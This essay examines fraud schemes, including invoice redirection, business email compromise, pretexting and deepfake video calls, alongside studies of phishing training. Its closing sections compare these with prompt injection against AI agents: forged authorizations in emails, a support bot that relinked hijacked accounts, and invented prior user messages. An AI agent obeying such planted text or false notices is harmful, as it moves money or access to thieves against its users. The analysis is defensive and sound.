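Asset misappropriation, in which an employee steals or misuses the employer's resources, occurred in 90% of cases, with a median loss of $100,000. Corruption, such as bribes and conflicts of interest, occurred in 45%, and false financial statements in 6%. One case could fall into several categories. Two kinds of asset misappropriation most resemble the payments in Dixon. Billing schemes, which include invoices from shell companies, made up 21% of all cases and ran for a median of 14 months. Check and payment tampering made up 10% and ran for a median of 13 months. Under tampering, the ACFE separately lists people who are authorized to write the checks they misuse, as Crundwell was.

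Thieves often relied on paperwork to conceal their frauds. Examiners, who could choose more than one answer, reported that the thief created false physical documents in 39% of cases and altered real ones in 33%. They reported false electronic documents in 28% and false transactions in the accounting system in 19%. Only 11% of the frauds involved no concealment. These percentages don't measure procedural camouflage, because the survey did not separate documents that helped a payment pass a check from documents that hid a theft afterwards. The 11% might also include camouflaged payments that involved no forgery.

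The survey covers only detected frauds, so 12 months is the typical length of a fraud that was eventually caught. Asking for each examiner's largest case pushes the losses upward, particularly since 29% of the examiners had investigated more than 20 cases in two years and reported only one. The answers are also the examiners' own judgments. The ACFE's headline estimate that organizations lose 5% of revenue to fraud is weaker still, because it comes from asking examiners for their opinion.

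The survey also can't establish causes. The ACFE calculates that frauds cost a median of $9,400 a month, and interprets this as the cost of each further month undetected. Losses do build up over time, but frauds by senior people also tend to last longer. Those by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months and cost $475,000, compared with 8 months and $50,000 for ordinary employees. Senior people can move larger sums and have fewer people checking them, so catching a clerk's fraud a year earlier might save much less than a comparison of long and short frauds suggests. The monthly loss can also change within a single fraud. Crundwell took about $15,000 a month in 1991 and more than $480,000 a month in 2008.

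The same caution applies to the finding that organizations with more anti-fraud controls had smaller losses. The ACFE says only that the two are associated. Controls were not randomly assigned, and an organization that can afford more of them may also have better-trained staff or managers who take fraud more seriously.

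## Invoice fraud: a false claim fed into a sound payment process

Crundwell could write the city's checks herself. An outsider can't write the hospital's checks, but can send it a document that its staff will process. Invoice fraud means getting an organization to pay a bill it doesn't owe, or to pay a genuine bill into the wrong account. A sham supplier may bill for goods that nobody delivered, a real supplier may overcharge or bill twice, or a thief may redirect a payment that the hospital does owe. The three-way match works well against only some of these frauds and is useless against others.

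### Sham suppliers

Suppose a company that exists only on paper sends the hospital a $4,800 invoice for 400 boxes of gloves. The hospital never ordered them and the storekeeper has no delivery to count, so the software holds the invoice. The company also has no supplier record, so the payment run has no account to pay.

The thief therefore needs an insider to create the missing records, or a type of bill that isn't matched against them. Many organizations pay small bills and subscriptions without a purchase order, and services involve no delivery to count. A $900 invoice for website maintenance is more likely to be paid than one for gloves, since a busy manager may assume a colleague asked for the work.

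The trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights advises that whoever approves payments to a supplier should not also set that supplier up in the system. An employee who can do both can invent a company and then pay it.

### Inflated and duplicate bills

A real supplier already has a supplier record and a history of honest invoices, so an inflated invoice only has to pass the match. If the glove supplier charges $13 a box instead of $12, the invoice is $400 over the order and the software holds it. At $12.20 a box, the excess is only $80, or 1.7%, and a hospital with a 2% tolerance would pay. Sixty such orders would bring the supplier an extra $4,800.

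The supplier could also deliver 380 boxes and bill for 400. The match catches this if the storekeeper counts the boxes, but not if the storekeeper copies the number from the delivery note, because the supplier wrote the note as well as the invoice. The match also fails if the supplier bribes the buyer to agree to an inflated price. The order and the invoice then show the same price, and the record of goods received confirms only the quantity.

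A second bill for the same delivery fails if the software records how much of each order the supplier has already billed, because nothing remains on the order. Software that only compares the three documents will accept the second bill, since they agree as well as they did the first time. Some programs look for a repeated invoice number, but a supplier can change a digit. If the hospital catches the second bill, the supplier can plausibly call it a mistake, because honest suppliers sometimes bill twice.

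### A real debt paid into another account

A thief who wants to redirect a payment writes to the hospital in the supplier's name, says the supplier has changed banks, and waits for the next payment run. The thief does not alter the order, the delivery or the invoice.

| Fraud | Purchase order | Goods received | Amount billed | Result of the match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sham supplier | None | None | Nothing to compare it with | Held, unless an insider creates the records or the bill is exempt |
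| Inflated price | Real | Real | Higher than the order | Held if the excess is above the tolerance |
| Second bill for one delivery | Real, but already billed | Real, but already billed | Agrees with the order | Held if the software tracks earlier bills |
| Real debt, new account | Real | Real | Correct | Passes |

The redirected payment passes the match because every record being compared is true. The hospital ordered the gloves, received them and owes exactly $4,800. Thieves may prefer large invoices, but redirected and honest invoices otherwise hardly differ on the features the match uses, so neither a stricter tolerance nor a more careful checker would help.

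The later checks also miss the fraud. The manager approves payment for gloves that the ward did receive. At reconciliation, the bank statement and the hospital's books both show the $4,800 payment. The first person with evidence that something is wrong usually works for the supplier, which has not received its money. If the hospital pays for gloves every week and the supplier waits 30 days before chasing a missing payment, the thief will have collected five payments, or $24,000, by then, and the hospital may still owe the supplier the full amount.

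### The company that borrowed a supplier's name

In the best-known case of this kind, Evaldas Rimasauskas organized a fraud that cost two of the world's largest technology companies more than $120 million between 2013 and 2015. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison For Theft*, he registered a company in Latvia under the same name as an Asian manufacturer of computer hardware and opened accounts for it at banks in Latvia and Cyprus. Staff at the two American companies then received emails that seemed to come from the manufacturer's employees, with instructions to pay what the companies owed the manufacturer into the new accounts, and they did.

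The prosecutors did not name the companies. NBC News reported in *Lithuanian pleads guilty in U.S. to $100 million fraud against Google, Facebook* that Quanta Computer of Taiwan had confirmed it was the manufacturer, and that a Lithuanian court order identified the victims. According to the order, Facebook lost $99 million and Google lost $23 million, which agrees with the total prosecutors gave at sentencing. Their press release from nine months earlier, *Lithuanian Man Pleads Guilty To Wire Fraud*, put the total at over $100 million.

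Both victims regularly made multimillion-dollar purchases from the real manufacturer, so large payments to a company of that name were routine and Rimasauskas did not have to invent a business relationship. Because the Latvian company legally had the same name, anyone who compared the payee with the account holder would have found a match. Registering a company costs very little next to $120 million, so by Bacharach and Gambetta's test a matching name is a poor sign of identity.

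The account numbers and probably the countries would have looked new to anyone who compared them with earlier payments. The press releases don't describe the checks at Google and Facebook, so it is unclear whether staff never made that comparison or made it and accepted an explanation.

The emails got the money out of the victims' accounts, but the scheme also had to get past the banks. A bank might well notice a little-known company that received tens of millions of dollars and quickly wired them to Hungary or Hong Kong. To give the banks a reason for the payments, Rimasauskas arranged for them to receive forged invoices, contracts and letters. These carried what looked like the signatures of the victims' executives and the victims' corporate stamps.

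News reports often describe this part differently from the prosecutors. The technology news site CyberScoop wrote that Rimasauskas sent the companies fraudulent invoices, and NBC News wrote that he claimed they owed the supplier money. If the bills were invented, they would have had to pass a check against orders and deliveries, and the case would be evidence of how well Google and Facebook ran that check. In the prosecutors' account the debts were real, so they would have passed even a perfect check. The prosecutors' version deserves more weight because it follows the indictment to which Rimasauskas pleaded guilty, though the emails may also have had invoices attached.

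Lithuanian authorities arrested Rimasauskas in March 2017. In December 2019 a federal judge in Manhattan sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution.

### Nine listed companies and their controls

Prosecutors called Rimasauskas's scheme a business email compromise, a fraud in which a thief uses a false or hijacked email account to obtain a transfer of money. In October 2018 the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published an investigation of nine listed companies that had lost nearly $100 million to such frauds. The SEC examined whether they had broken a law that requires listed companies to maintain internal accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that money moves only with management's authorization. It decided not to punish any of them.

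Each company lost at least $1 million and two lost more than $30 million, according to *SEC Issues Report on Cybersecurity Internal Controls* (2018), a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. Most of the money was never recovered. Some thieves posed as suppliers and others as the company's executives.

The thieves who posed as suppliers first broke into the email accounts of the companies' real foreign suppliers. According to the SEC's account, quoted in CFO, a publication for finance executives, they next wrote to the staff who bought goods from these suppliers and learned about actual purchase orders and invoices. They then asked for a change of bank details and attached altered invoices that showed the new account.

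Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues report in *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies* that the purchasing staff passed the new details to the accounting staff who kept the supplier records. This handover probably helped the thieves. The accountants could easily have assumed that the purchasing staff, who dealt with the supplier regularly, had already checked the account number, while the purchasing staff assumed that checking it was the accountants' job.

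The emails from supposed executives were much cruder. They typically described an urgent and secret foreign deal and referred the recipient to an outside lawyer, who gave the wiring instructions. Downes and colleagues note that the thieves generally used the names of real lawyers and law firms, and sometimes implied that the SEC itself was supervising the deal. Many of the emails contained spelling mistakes. The recipients were mostly mid-level employees who rarely heard from the executive and did not normally handle such transactions.

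These emails are evidence that camouflage doesn't explain every successful invoice or payment fraud. The requests obviously differed from the recipients' routine, and staff paid anyway. Deference to a chief executive and reluctance to break a supposed secret explain that better than any resemblance to routine requests. Camouflage may still have mattered at the bank, which received a properly formed instruction from a customer's real finance department. The weight each explanation deserves also depends on how many of the nine cases involved false suppliers and how many involved false executives, but the law firms' summaries don't give those numbers.

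### Why the SEC blamed staff's understanding of the controls

The companies' procedures set levels of authorization for payment requests, required management to approve outgoing wires, and called for verification of any change to supplier data. Hunton Andrews Kurth reports that employees interpreted these rules to mean that the emails they were supposed to check were themselves enough to justify a large transfer or a change of bank details.

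One company required two people to authorize wire payments. The employee who received the false email told subordinates to sign off on the wires, although they were not qualified to do so. At another company, an employee misread the authorization policy and thought he could approve amounts that only the chief financial officer could approve. In two cases the chief accounting officer started the payments, so inexperience can't explain all of the failures.

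The SEC concluded that the frauds succeeded because the responsible staff did not understand the controls well enough or missed signs that the emails were unreliable. That explanation fits the cases of impersonated executives well. A clerk who understood why a second person must approve a wire would not have chosen an approver who couldn't judge it, and the emails contained visible spelling mistakes.

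It fits the hijacked supplier accounts less well. Those messages came from the supplier's genuine address and could refer to real orders, so staff had few signs of fraud to notice. An employee who replied to the email to verify the change would have reached the thief. Better training helps only if the rule requires staff to confirm the change through a route the thief does not control, such as a phone number already on file. A rule that only requires staff to "verify" the change leaves them to choose the method, so the rule is partly at fault if they choose one that fails.

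Another law firm, Gibson Dunn (2018), objected that the SEC's guidance was too vague to follow. In its report, the SEC told companies to adjust their controls to current risks but left them to work out which controls would be enough. Gibson Dunn added that SEC staff often argue that controls were inadequate by definition if they failed to prevent misconduct. That reasoning is circular, and so is inferring that a fraud was well camouflaged because it succeeded.

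Outsiders discovered many of the frauds. One company made 14 wire payments over several weeks at the request of someone posing as an executive before a foreign bank uncovered the scheme. Another sent a thief the payments for eight of a supplier's invoices over several months and found out only when the supplier complained about late payment. The company's own records gave it little reason to investigate because they showed all eight invoices as paid.

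After the frauds, each company strengthened its training, payment authorization, verification of changes to supplier data, account reconciliation and notices of outgoing payments. Such notices could considerably shorten a fraud like the one with eight invoices. If a company notifies the supplier on the day of each payment, the supplier can report within days that the money has not arrived, unless the thief intercepts the notice, for example by deleting it from a supplier mailbox the thief still controls.

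### The FBI's figures for 2025

Nine companies cannot show how common these frauds are. The broadest US count comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals for business email compromise.

| Year | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
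| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

Only investment fraud cost complainants more in 2025. Complaints rose by 16% that year and losses by 10%, so the average loss fell for the second year in a row. Some sources pair the 2025 losses with the 2024 count of 21,442 complaints, which inflates the average to $142,000.

The average is probably well above the typical loss, because a few transfers of several million dollars raise it. The total also covers more than invoice fraud. The FBI's definition includes individual victims as well as businesses, and thieves who use phone numbers or virtual meetings as well as email. It can cover home buyers who receive false instructions for sending their purchase money, and companies that obey someone posing as their chief executive. But the figures leave out victims who never complained to the center, and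 they would not normally include an employee who bills through a sham company. The $3.05 billion is therefore a rough guide to the scale of the problem and doesn't measure losses from redirected invoices alone.

In 2025, only 135 complaints about business email compromise mentioned AI. These involved losses of $30 million, about 1% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because victims often cannot tell whether a person or a language model wrote an email.

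Victims who report quickly have some chance of getting their money back. An FBI team asks banks to freeze stolen funds before thieves can move them. In 2025 it acted on 3,900 incidents of several kinds of fraud, involving $1.16 billion, and froze $679 million, or 58%. The nine companies in the SEC's investigation recovered a much smaller share of their losses, but the FBI's rate covers only the cases its team took up, which probably include more victims who noticed early.

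In one of the team's cases, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to a thief in April 2025. A month earlier, a senior citizen in Missouri who was closing on a property had received an email, apparently from the title company, with instructions to wire $1.3 million to the same account. The team asked for a freeze at that time and learned that the account's owner was also a scam victim and had instructions to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. When the FBI's Portland office reported the city's loss, the team recognized the account and alerted the bank that held it. That bank asked the city's bank to confirm the wire instructions, which turned out to be false, and the city's bank issued a recall. The account's history revealed the fraud, but nobody who handled the payment at city hall would normally have had access to it.

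## Pretexting: a false identity that knows the procedure

The victims of invoice fraud mostly paid because of an email or an attached document. A thief who phones or walks in usually has no letterhead to show and has to persuade people by talking.

A pretext is a false identity or story that makes a request look routine. Most pretexts combine a claim about who is asking with knowledge of how the organization handles such requests. For example, two people might call a hospital's accounts department, both falsely claiming to work for its glove supplier. One asks the clerk to change the supplier's bank account. The other quotes the order number for 400 boxes of gloves and asks whether the form for new bank details still has to arrive before Thursday's payment run. The clerk is much more likely to believe the second caller, who knows the order number and the procedure.

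Some of this knowledge works like a password, because the clerk assumes that only the real supplier would have the order number. Using the right words and following the steps in order also makes the call sound routine, so the clerk has no reason to question it. A thief who knows the procedure can also avoid extra checks, for example by keeping a request below the amount that needs a manager's approval.

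A name alone does little of this. In a large organization, the clerk may never have met the person the caller claims to be, and so can check the caller's identity only by asking for something that person should know.

### Stanley Rifkin and the code of the day

In October 1978 Stanley Rifkin, a computer consultant, stole $10.2 million from Security Pacific National Bank in Los Angeles by telephone. He had learned its procedures while working for a computer firm that did business with the bank, according to bank officials quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *Bank may make $5M profit on theft*. Paul Smith, an executive vice-president, said Rifkin also knew the layout and the people.

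According to the FBI's account in Time's *The Ultimate Heist*, Rifkin went to the bank's headquarters on October 25 and talked his way into the wire transfer room, where staff sent money to other banks. There he learned the secret codes that the bank used to authorize transfers and changed every day. Taber (1978), in *On Computer Crime (Senate Bill S. 240)*, adds that Rifkin got the password by watching the operators work in a room he should not have been allowed to enter.

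Rifkin got in under his real identity, and only the implied reason for his visit was false. The staff knew him, and Smith said they assumed he had come on the same business as several months earlier.

Later that day he phoned the wire room as "Mike Hansen" of the bank's international division. He recited the codes and ordered a transfer of $10.2 million to an account at the Irving Trust Company in New York. The bank made about 1,500 transfers a day, worth up to $4 billion, so the average was at most about $2.7 million. Rifkin's order was roughly four times that, but apparently no one hesitated.

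The code showed only that a caller had learned that day's code, although it was meant to prove that the caller had authority to move money. Changing it daily would have stopped a thief with an old code, but Rifkin called within hours of seeing the new one.

Taber writes that Rifkin gave the wrong bank number on his first call, got the correct one from bank officials and succeeded on his second. Taber gives no source for this episode, so it deserves less confidence than the rest of the story. If it is right, the two calls come close to an experiment, because the false identity and the code were presumably the same both times, and correcting one number turned a failure into a $10.2 million transfer. The wire room's check did stop an order with a mistake in it. But other employees supplied the correct number, probably because it seemed like an ordinary question from a colleague and they had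 no reason to connect it with a theft.

The scheme involved another pretext. Rifkin planned to buy diamonds with the money, and the Soviet diamond-trading firm Russalmaz wanted to know that its customer could pay. A "Mr. Nelson" of Security Pacific sent the firm's Geneva office a message confirming that the buyer's company had the funds, and later phoned. A bank reference is a normal part of a large purchase. When Time published its article, the FBI still did not know who Nelson was.

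Bank officials did not realize the money was gone until the FBI told them eight days after the theft. A former business associate whom Rifkin had asked to help sell the diamonds had tipped off the FBI.

Newspapers called the theft a computer crime, which Taber disputed. *The Investigation of Computer Crime* (Becker, 1980), a guide for investigators, reports that one of the bank's own executives said the thief had used no hardware more sophisticated than a telephone. The bank had an interest in protecting its computers' reputation, but the known facts support the executive. Rifkin pleaded guilty to two counts of wire fraud and asked for probation so that he could teach bank officials how to prevent such thefts. The judge instead sentenced him to eight years in prison, the Press reported in *Computer thief jailed* (1979).

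### Hewlett-Packard and the phone records

People also use pretexts to get information. In 2006, Hewlett-Packard was trying to find out which of its directors had leaked board discussions to the press. Investigators working for the company obtained the private phone records of directors and journalists by posing as the account holders.

Mike Hansen could be anyone in the international division, but a phone company gives a customer's records only to that customer, so the investigators had to impersonate particular people. The phone company could still check only what the person knew. AT&T told Thomas Perkins, a director who had resigned over the investigation, that someone had accessed his home phone records by supplying his phone number and the last four digits of his Social Security number. Those digits may have been enough to tell apart two customers with the same name, but employers, banks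 and insurers routinely hold them, so they were poor evidence that the person supplying them was Perkins.

Theft of information is also harder to notice than theft of money. Perkins still had his phone service and AT&T still had its records, so neither was missing anything. Perkins learned what had happened because he already knew about the investigation and asked.

Hewlett-Packard paid $14.5 million to settle a civil case brought by California's attorney general. A federal law signed in January 2007 made it a crime to obtain phone records by pretexting.

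### Arup and the faked colleagues

Arup, a British engineering firm, lost about $25 million in early 2024 to thieves who put much more work into the false identity. According to the Hong Kong police, an employee in the city received a message, supposedly from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud. The thieves then invited the employee to a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues. They had made the fakes from publicly available recordings. After the call, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

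This case suggests that knowledge of procedure does not always matter more than identity. The employee was suspicious of the irregular request for a secret transaction, but familiar faces and voices overcame that suspicion. The police said the figures on the screen mostly gave orders and hardly interacted with the employee, so detailed knowledge of Arup's payment procedures probably contributed little.

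The difference seems to be what each victim checked. Security Pacific's operators checked for a code, so Rifkin needed the code but could invent the name. The Arup employee relied on recognizing people. For most of history, a live conversation with several familiar colleagues was nearly impossible to fake, which made it an excellent sign by Bacharach and Gambetta's test. Software has since cut the cost of faking one to far below $25 million.

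### Can staff learn to recognize a pretext?

Most large experiments on training concern phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get the reader to click a link or reveal a password. A phishing email is a written pretext, but unlike a caller, it can't answer questions or adapt to the target's doubts.

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) randomly assigned employees of a US-based financial technology firm to three groups. One group watched video lectures and took a quiz. Another did the same and then practiced on sample emails. A small control group had its training after the experiment. Each of the 12,511 people who completed the study received one simulated phishing email within three months.

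| Group | People | Clicked on the link | Reported the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Lectures and quiz | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Lectures, quiz and exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

The differences were not statistically significant for clicks (p = 0.450) or reports (p = 0.417). Rozema and Davis also report an effect size of 0.000 for training, measured as η², the share of the variation in people's behavior that a factor accounts for.

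The study's weakness is its control group, which was small because the firm required most staff to complete their annual training on time. A rough calculation from the click rates gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 percentage points fewer clicks with training to 3.5 points more. A large average benefit is therefore unlikely, but training could still have prevented a fifth of the clicks. Since the firm trains its staff every year, many people in the control group had probably taken an earlier course, in which case the experiment measured the effect of one additional course.

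The difficulty of the email made a clearer difference. Security staff rated each email on a scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which considers how many visible flaws an email has and how well its subject fits the recipient's normal work. People clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones, which had few flaws and fitted the work well. Procedural camouflage would predict this, but the rating combines flaws with fit, so it can't show how much each contributed. η² was still only 0.007, but a factor that doubles the click rate can have a tiny η² when most people don't click, so the click rates are a better guide to practical importance.

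Training may have helped with the hard emails. Its effect on clicks was 9 to 10 points more favorable for hard emails than for easy ones, which trained staff seemed to click more often than untrained staff did. Rozema and Davis treat the overall interaction between training and difficulty as not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. But only about 170 untrained people would have received a hard email, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. In an earlier poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), apparently about the same project, Rozema and Davis announced that interactive training raised reporting by 37% compared with the control group. In the full paper, the increase is about 11% and not significant.

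In a larger trial, described in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organization over eight months. They also concluded that training offered limited value. heise online reported the result under the headline *Improvement of only 1.7 percent*.

*Informing, simulating experience, or both* (Baillon, de Bruin and colleagues, 2019) reports more encouraging results from a field experiment with more than 10,000 employees of a Dutch ministry. Information about phishing and experience of a simulated attack each substantially reduced the share of people who gave away their password, but combining the two did not reduce it further. People disclose a password only after clicking, and some may click out of curiosity and then stop. Training could therefore plausibly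 reduce disclosure without changing the click rate much.

Some training may even backfire. Many organizations show a lesson to anyone who clicks on a simulated phishing link. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) studied this practice in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, using records of 19,341 university employees over 17 campaigns. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for everyone else. Most of that gap came from lasting differences between people. After adjusting for those, the researchers estimated that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The effect was stronger when the next email used similar cues, and some lesson designs largely removed it. Because every click led to a lesson, the records can't separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click.

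Training seems to reduce clicks on phishing links only slightly, at best. The evidence on passwords is better but older. Training would probably have helped even less at Security Pacific. The operator who took Rifkin's call asked for the right code and received it, so even someone trained to spot suspicious requests would have had little to notice.

Rozema and Davis found that early reporting offered a form of protection that did not depend on training. Of the 17 emails that drew both clicks and reports, about half were reported before anyone clicked, which could give the security team time to warn others. When a caller speaks to only one operator, no colleague can report the call first.

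### Why a shared sign gets copied

Everyone who ordered or carried out transfers had to know the daily code, and any of them could expose it. If 50 people knew the code and each had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it on a given day, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. That is roughly 12 working days a year. These numbers are invented, but the risk grows with every person who needs the secret to do their job. The last four digits of a Social Security number are a worse secret because many organizations hold them and they almost never change.

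An attacker can also copy a sign of legitimacy without any leak, as Litvak (2026) showed in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*. Litvak's instructions told language models that screened email to check whether the sender's address and the link used the same internet domain. The best of these instructions caught 93.7% of phishing emails with a false alarm rate of 3.8%. But anyone can register a domain and use it for both, and the detection rate fell by up to half on emails that did this.

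How well a check on domains alone can work depends on how often the domains match in phishing emails. In Litvak's test set, they matched in 98.4% of the legitimate emails and 7.3% of the 1,000 phishing emails, so such a check could achieve a gap of 0.91 between its detection rate and its false alarm rate. If the domains matched in every phishing email, the largest possible gap would be 0.016. The models did better than that because they could also use the rest of the email.

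Security Pacific could have had staff calculate a separate code for each transfer, based on the amount and the receiving account. A code that Rifkin copied from someone else's $2 million transfer would then not have worked for his own. He would have had to learn how to calculate the code, which is harder to pick up by looking over an operator's shoulder, though several people would still have shared that secret.

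## Is a deceived AI agent like a deceived employee?

Rifkin could not move Security Pacific's money himself. He needed an operator who could, and the operator needed only to hear the right code. An AI agent that pays a hospital's bills is in much the same position as that operator, which suggests an argument by analogy:

1. Frauds succeed where checks rest on features that a thief can copy.
2. An agent decides from the emails, invoices and letters that a clerk would otherwise read, and a thief can copy those.
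3. The agent holds authority that the thief lacks.
4. The schemes that work on clerks should therefore work on agents, and the remedies that protect clerks should protect agents too.

The human cases support the claim about copyable features, and new cases keep appearing. Schneier on Security (2026), security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog, describes a fraud on luxury hotels. The attackers used a false booking request to get into a reservations inbox, copied the genuine refund requests in it, and got false ones approved.

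Each kind of fraud has a rough counterpart for agents.

| Human fraud | Counterpart for an AI agent | Why it can pass a check |
|---|---|---|
| Embezzlement | A third-party skill or tool misuses its standing access to the organization's systems | The access is genuine |
| Invoice fraud | The agent processes a false invoice or a false notice of new bank details | The document matches honest ones |
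| Pretexting | A message falsely claims that someone in charge has approved a step | The approval would look the same if it were real |

Embezzlement fits least well. A skill has no debts to hide, and one written to steal is legally closer to larceny, because its author intended to steal before gaining access. But a permissions check would stop neither an embezzler nor such a skill. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that a system's permissions may formally authorize a harmful action by an agent even when the action violates what the organization intended.

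### Hardy's confused deputy

Computer scientists have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its authority on behalf of the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also had to record usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there.

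The billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging notes there. The compiler had permission to write to that directory, so the operating system allowed it, and the notes replaced the billing records.

The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. Hardy argues that the compiler drew authority from two sources, Tymshare and the customer, and had no way to keep them apart. He proposes using capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. Customers would give the compiler a capability for their own output file, but they couldn't give it one for the billing file because they had none.

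*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection in similar terms. The agent has permission to read an outsider's email but not to take orders from it. If the agent follows those orders, the outsider acts with the user's authority. The possible damage then depends on how much authority the agent has at that moment, however simple the message is.

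In a case that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) discussed in June, hackers took over prominent Instagram accounts simply by asking Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. A missing check probably explains this better than camouflage does, since the bot apparently didn't verify that the person asking owned the account.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses "confused deputy" more narrowly. In its example, a logged-in user asks an agent for all employees' salaries, which the agent is allowed to look up but the user is not. The agent should apply the user's permissions instead of its own.

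That rule doesn't settle what to do with a supplier's email. The real glove supplier has no right to edit the hospital's supplier record either, yet the hospital wants the agent to enter the new account if the notice is genuine. Tymshare never wanted a customer's notes in its billing file, so it could solve the problem by withholding permission. If the hospital withholds permission from its agent, it blocks genuine changes as well as false ones, and someone else has to tell them apart.

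### OpenAI's comparison with a customer service worker

OpenAI argues for the analogy in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). It reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving away information or access. Early attackers could put a direct order to AI agents in a Wikipedia article, and models often obeyed. As models got better at ignoring such orders, attackers added details that made their requests look normal.

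OpenAI gives the example of an attack email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It looked like a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring, listed some ordinary tasks and stated that the recipient's AI assistant had full authorization for one of them. The attack worked in half of the tests when the user made one particular request. OpenAI says filters on incoming text usually miss such emails because recognizing them is as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the facts that would expose it.

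OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects that some customers will lie, so its software limits the refunds and flags suspicious messages. OpenAI advises developers to ask which controls should apply to a person in the same job, and to build those for the agent.

OpenAI, which sells agents, claims that attacks on them increasingly resemble social engineering, but it doesn't say how many attacks this claim is based on. Its advice does not depend on the claim, because a $50 limit on each refund works equally well against a customer's lie and a hidden instruction to the agent.

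### The critics

OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) and wrote that all of them were unlikely ever to be fully solved. The technology news site The Decoder called the comparison misleading in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*, because social engineering exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models. The Decoder argued that the comparison shifts responsibility to users, who can learn to recognize scams, when only OpenAI can fix its models.

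The trials of phishing training give little support to the part of the objection about learning, but the technical part is stronger. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains it in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form that expects ordinary data. Developers can prevent this completely by passing the data to the database separately, so it can never run as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C calls it "inherently confusable", unlike the deputy in Hardy's example, a compiler that programmers could fix.

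Developers label the text an AI agent reads to show whether it came from the user, a web page or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models infer who is speaking mainly from the style of the text, even when the label contradicts it. An accounts clerk can usually tell the sources apart, because the finance director's instructions and the supplier's invoices arrive separately and look different.

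Other critics worry more about the authority that users hand over. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted by Nolan (2025) in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, objects to delegating authority to a system without a clear permission model. A developer could act on that objection without changing the language model.

Newer models are much harder to fool with planted instructions. According to Willison, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in a test the company commissioned in July 2026. This counts against the idea that agents obey whatever they read, but the models still lack the firm boundary that a database has. Attackers can keep trying, so Surapani and colleagues consider even a failure rate of a few percent too high for irreversible actions.

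### Planted orders and false statements

The two sides are partly talking about different failures. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attribution confusion from judgment manipulation. In attribution confusion, an agent mistakes something in a document for its user's command, such as an emailed instruction to forward the whole inbox. In judgment manipulation, the document contains no command but distorts a decision that the agent has to base on it, as when a research paper includes self-praise to influence an AI reviewer.

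The critics are right about planted orders. A clerk who found a line at the bottom of an invoice telling all computers to pay a different account would not obey it and would probably report it. But the staff at Google and Facebook believed an email that gave false bank details for a supplier. They took it as information from the supplier, not as an order from their employer, and an agent could believe it for the same reason.

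Some attacks on agents contain no orders. Willison describes one that Johann Rehberger discovered against Anthropic's coding agent. Rehberger says it works 80% of the time. The agent downloads some files and runs code without noticing that the code will also run a harmful file from the download. As one of Willison's readers pointed out, the agent never follows a malicious instruction.

A forged message can combine the two failures. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) found that the most common successful trick in their tests was an email quoting an invented earlier message from the user. The agent treated the quoted message as the user's instruction. Clerks can make the same mistake when someone forwards a forged note from the finance director.

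Qu and colleagues also propose a standard for sound judgment. If q is the user's request, d the documents the agent must read, and δ an addition that doesn't affect the right answer, then the agent's decision J should stay the same:

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

This works for self-praise in a research paper, which a good reviewer can ignore, but it helps less with a notice of new bank details. The agent should change its decision in response to a genuine notice but not a forged one, and the two may be worded identically.

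### When honest and false requests look the same

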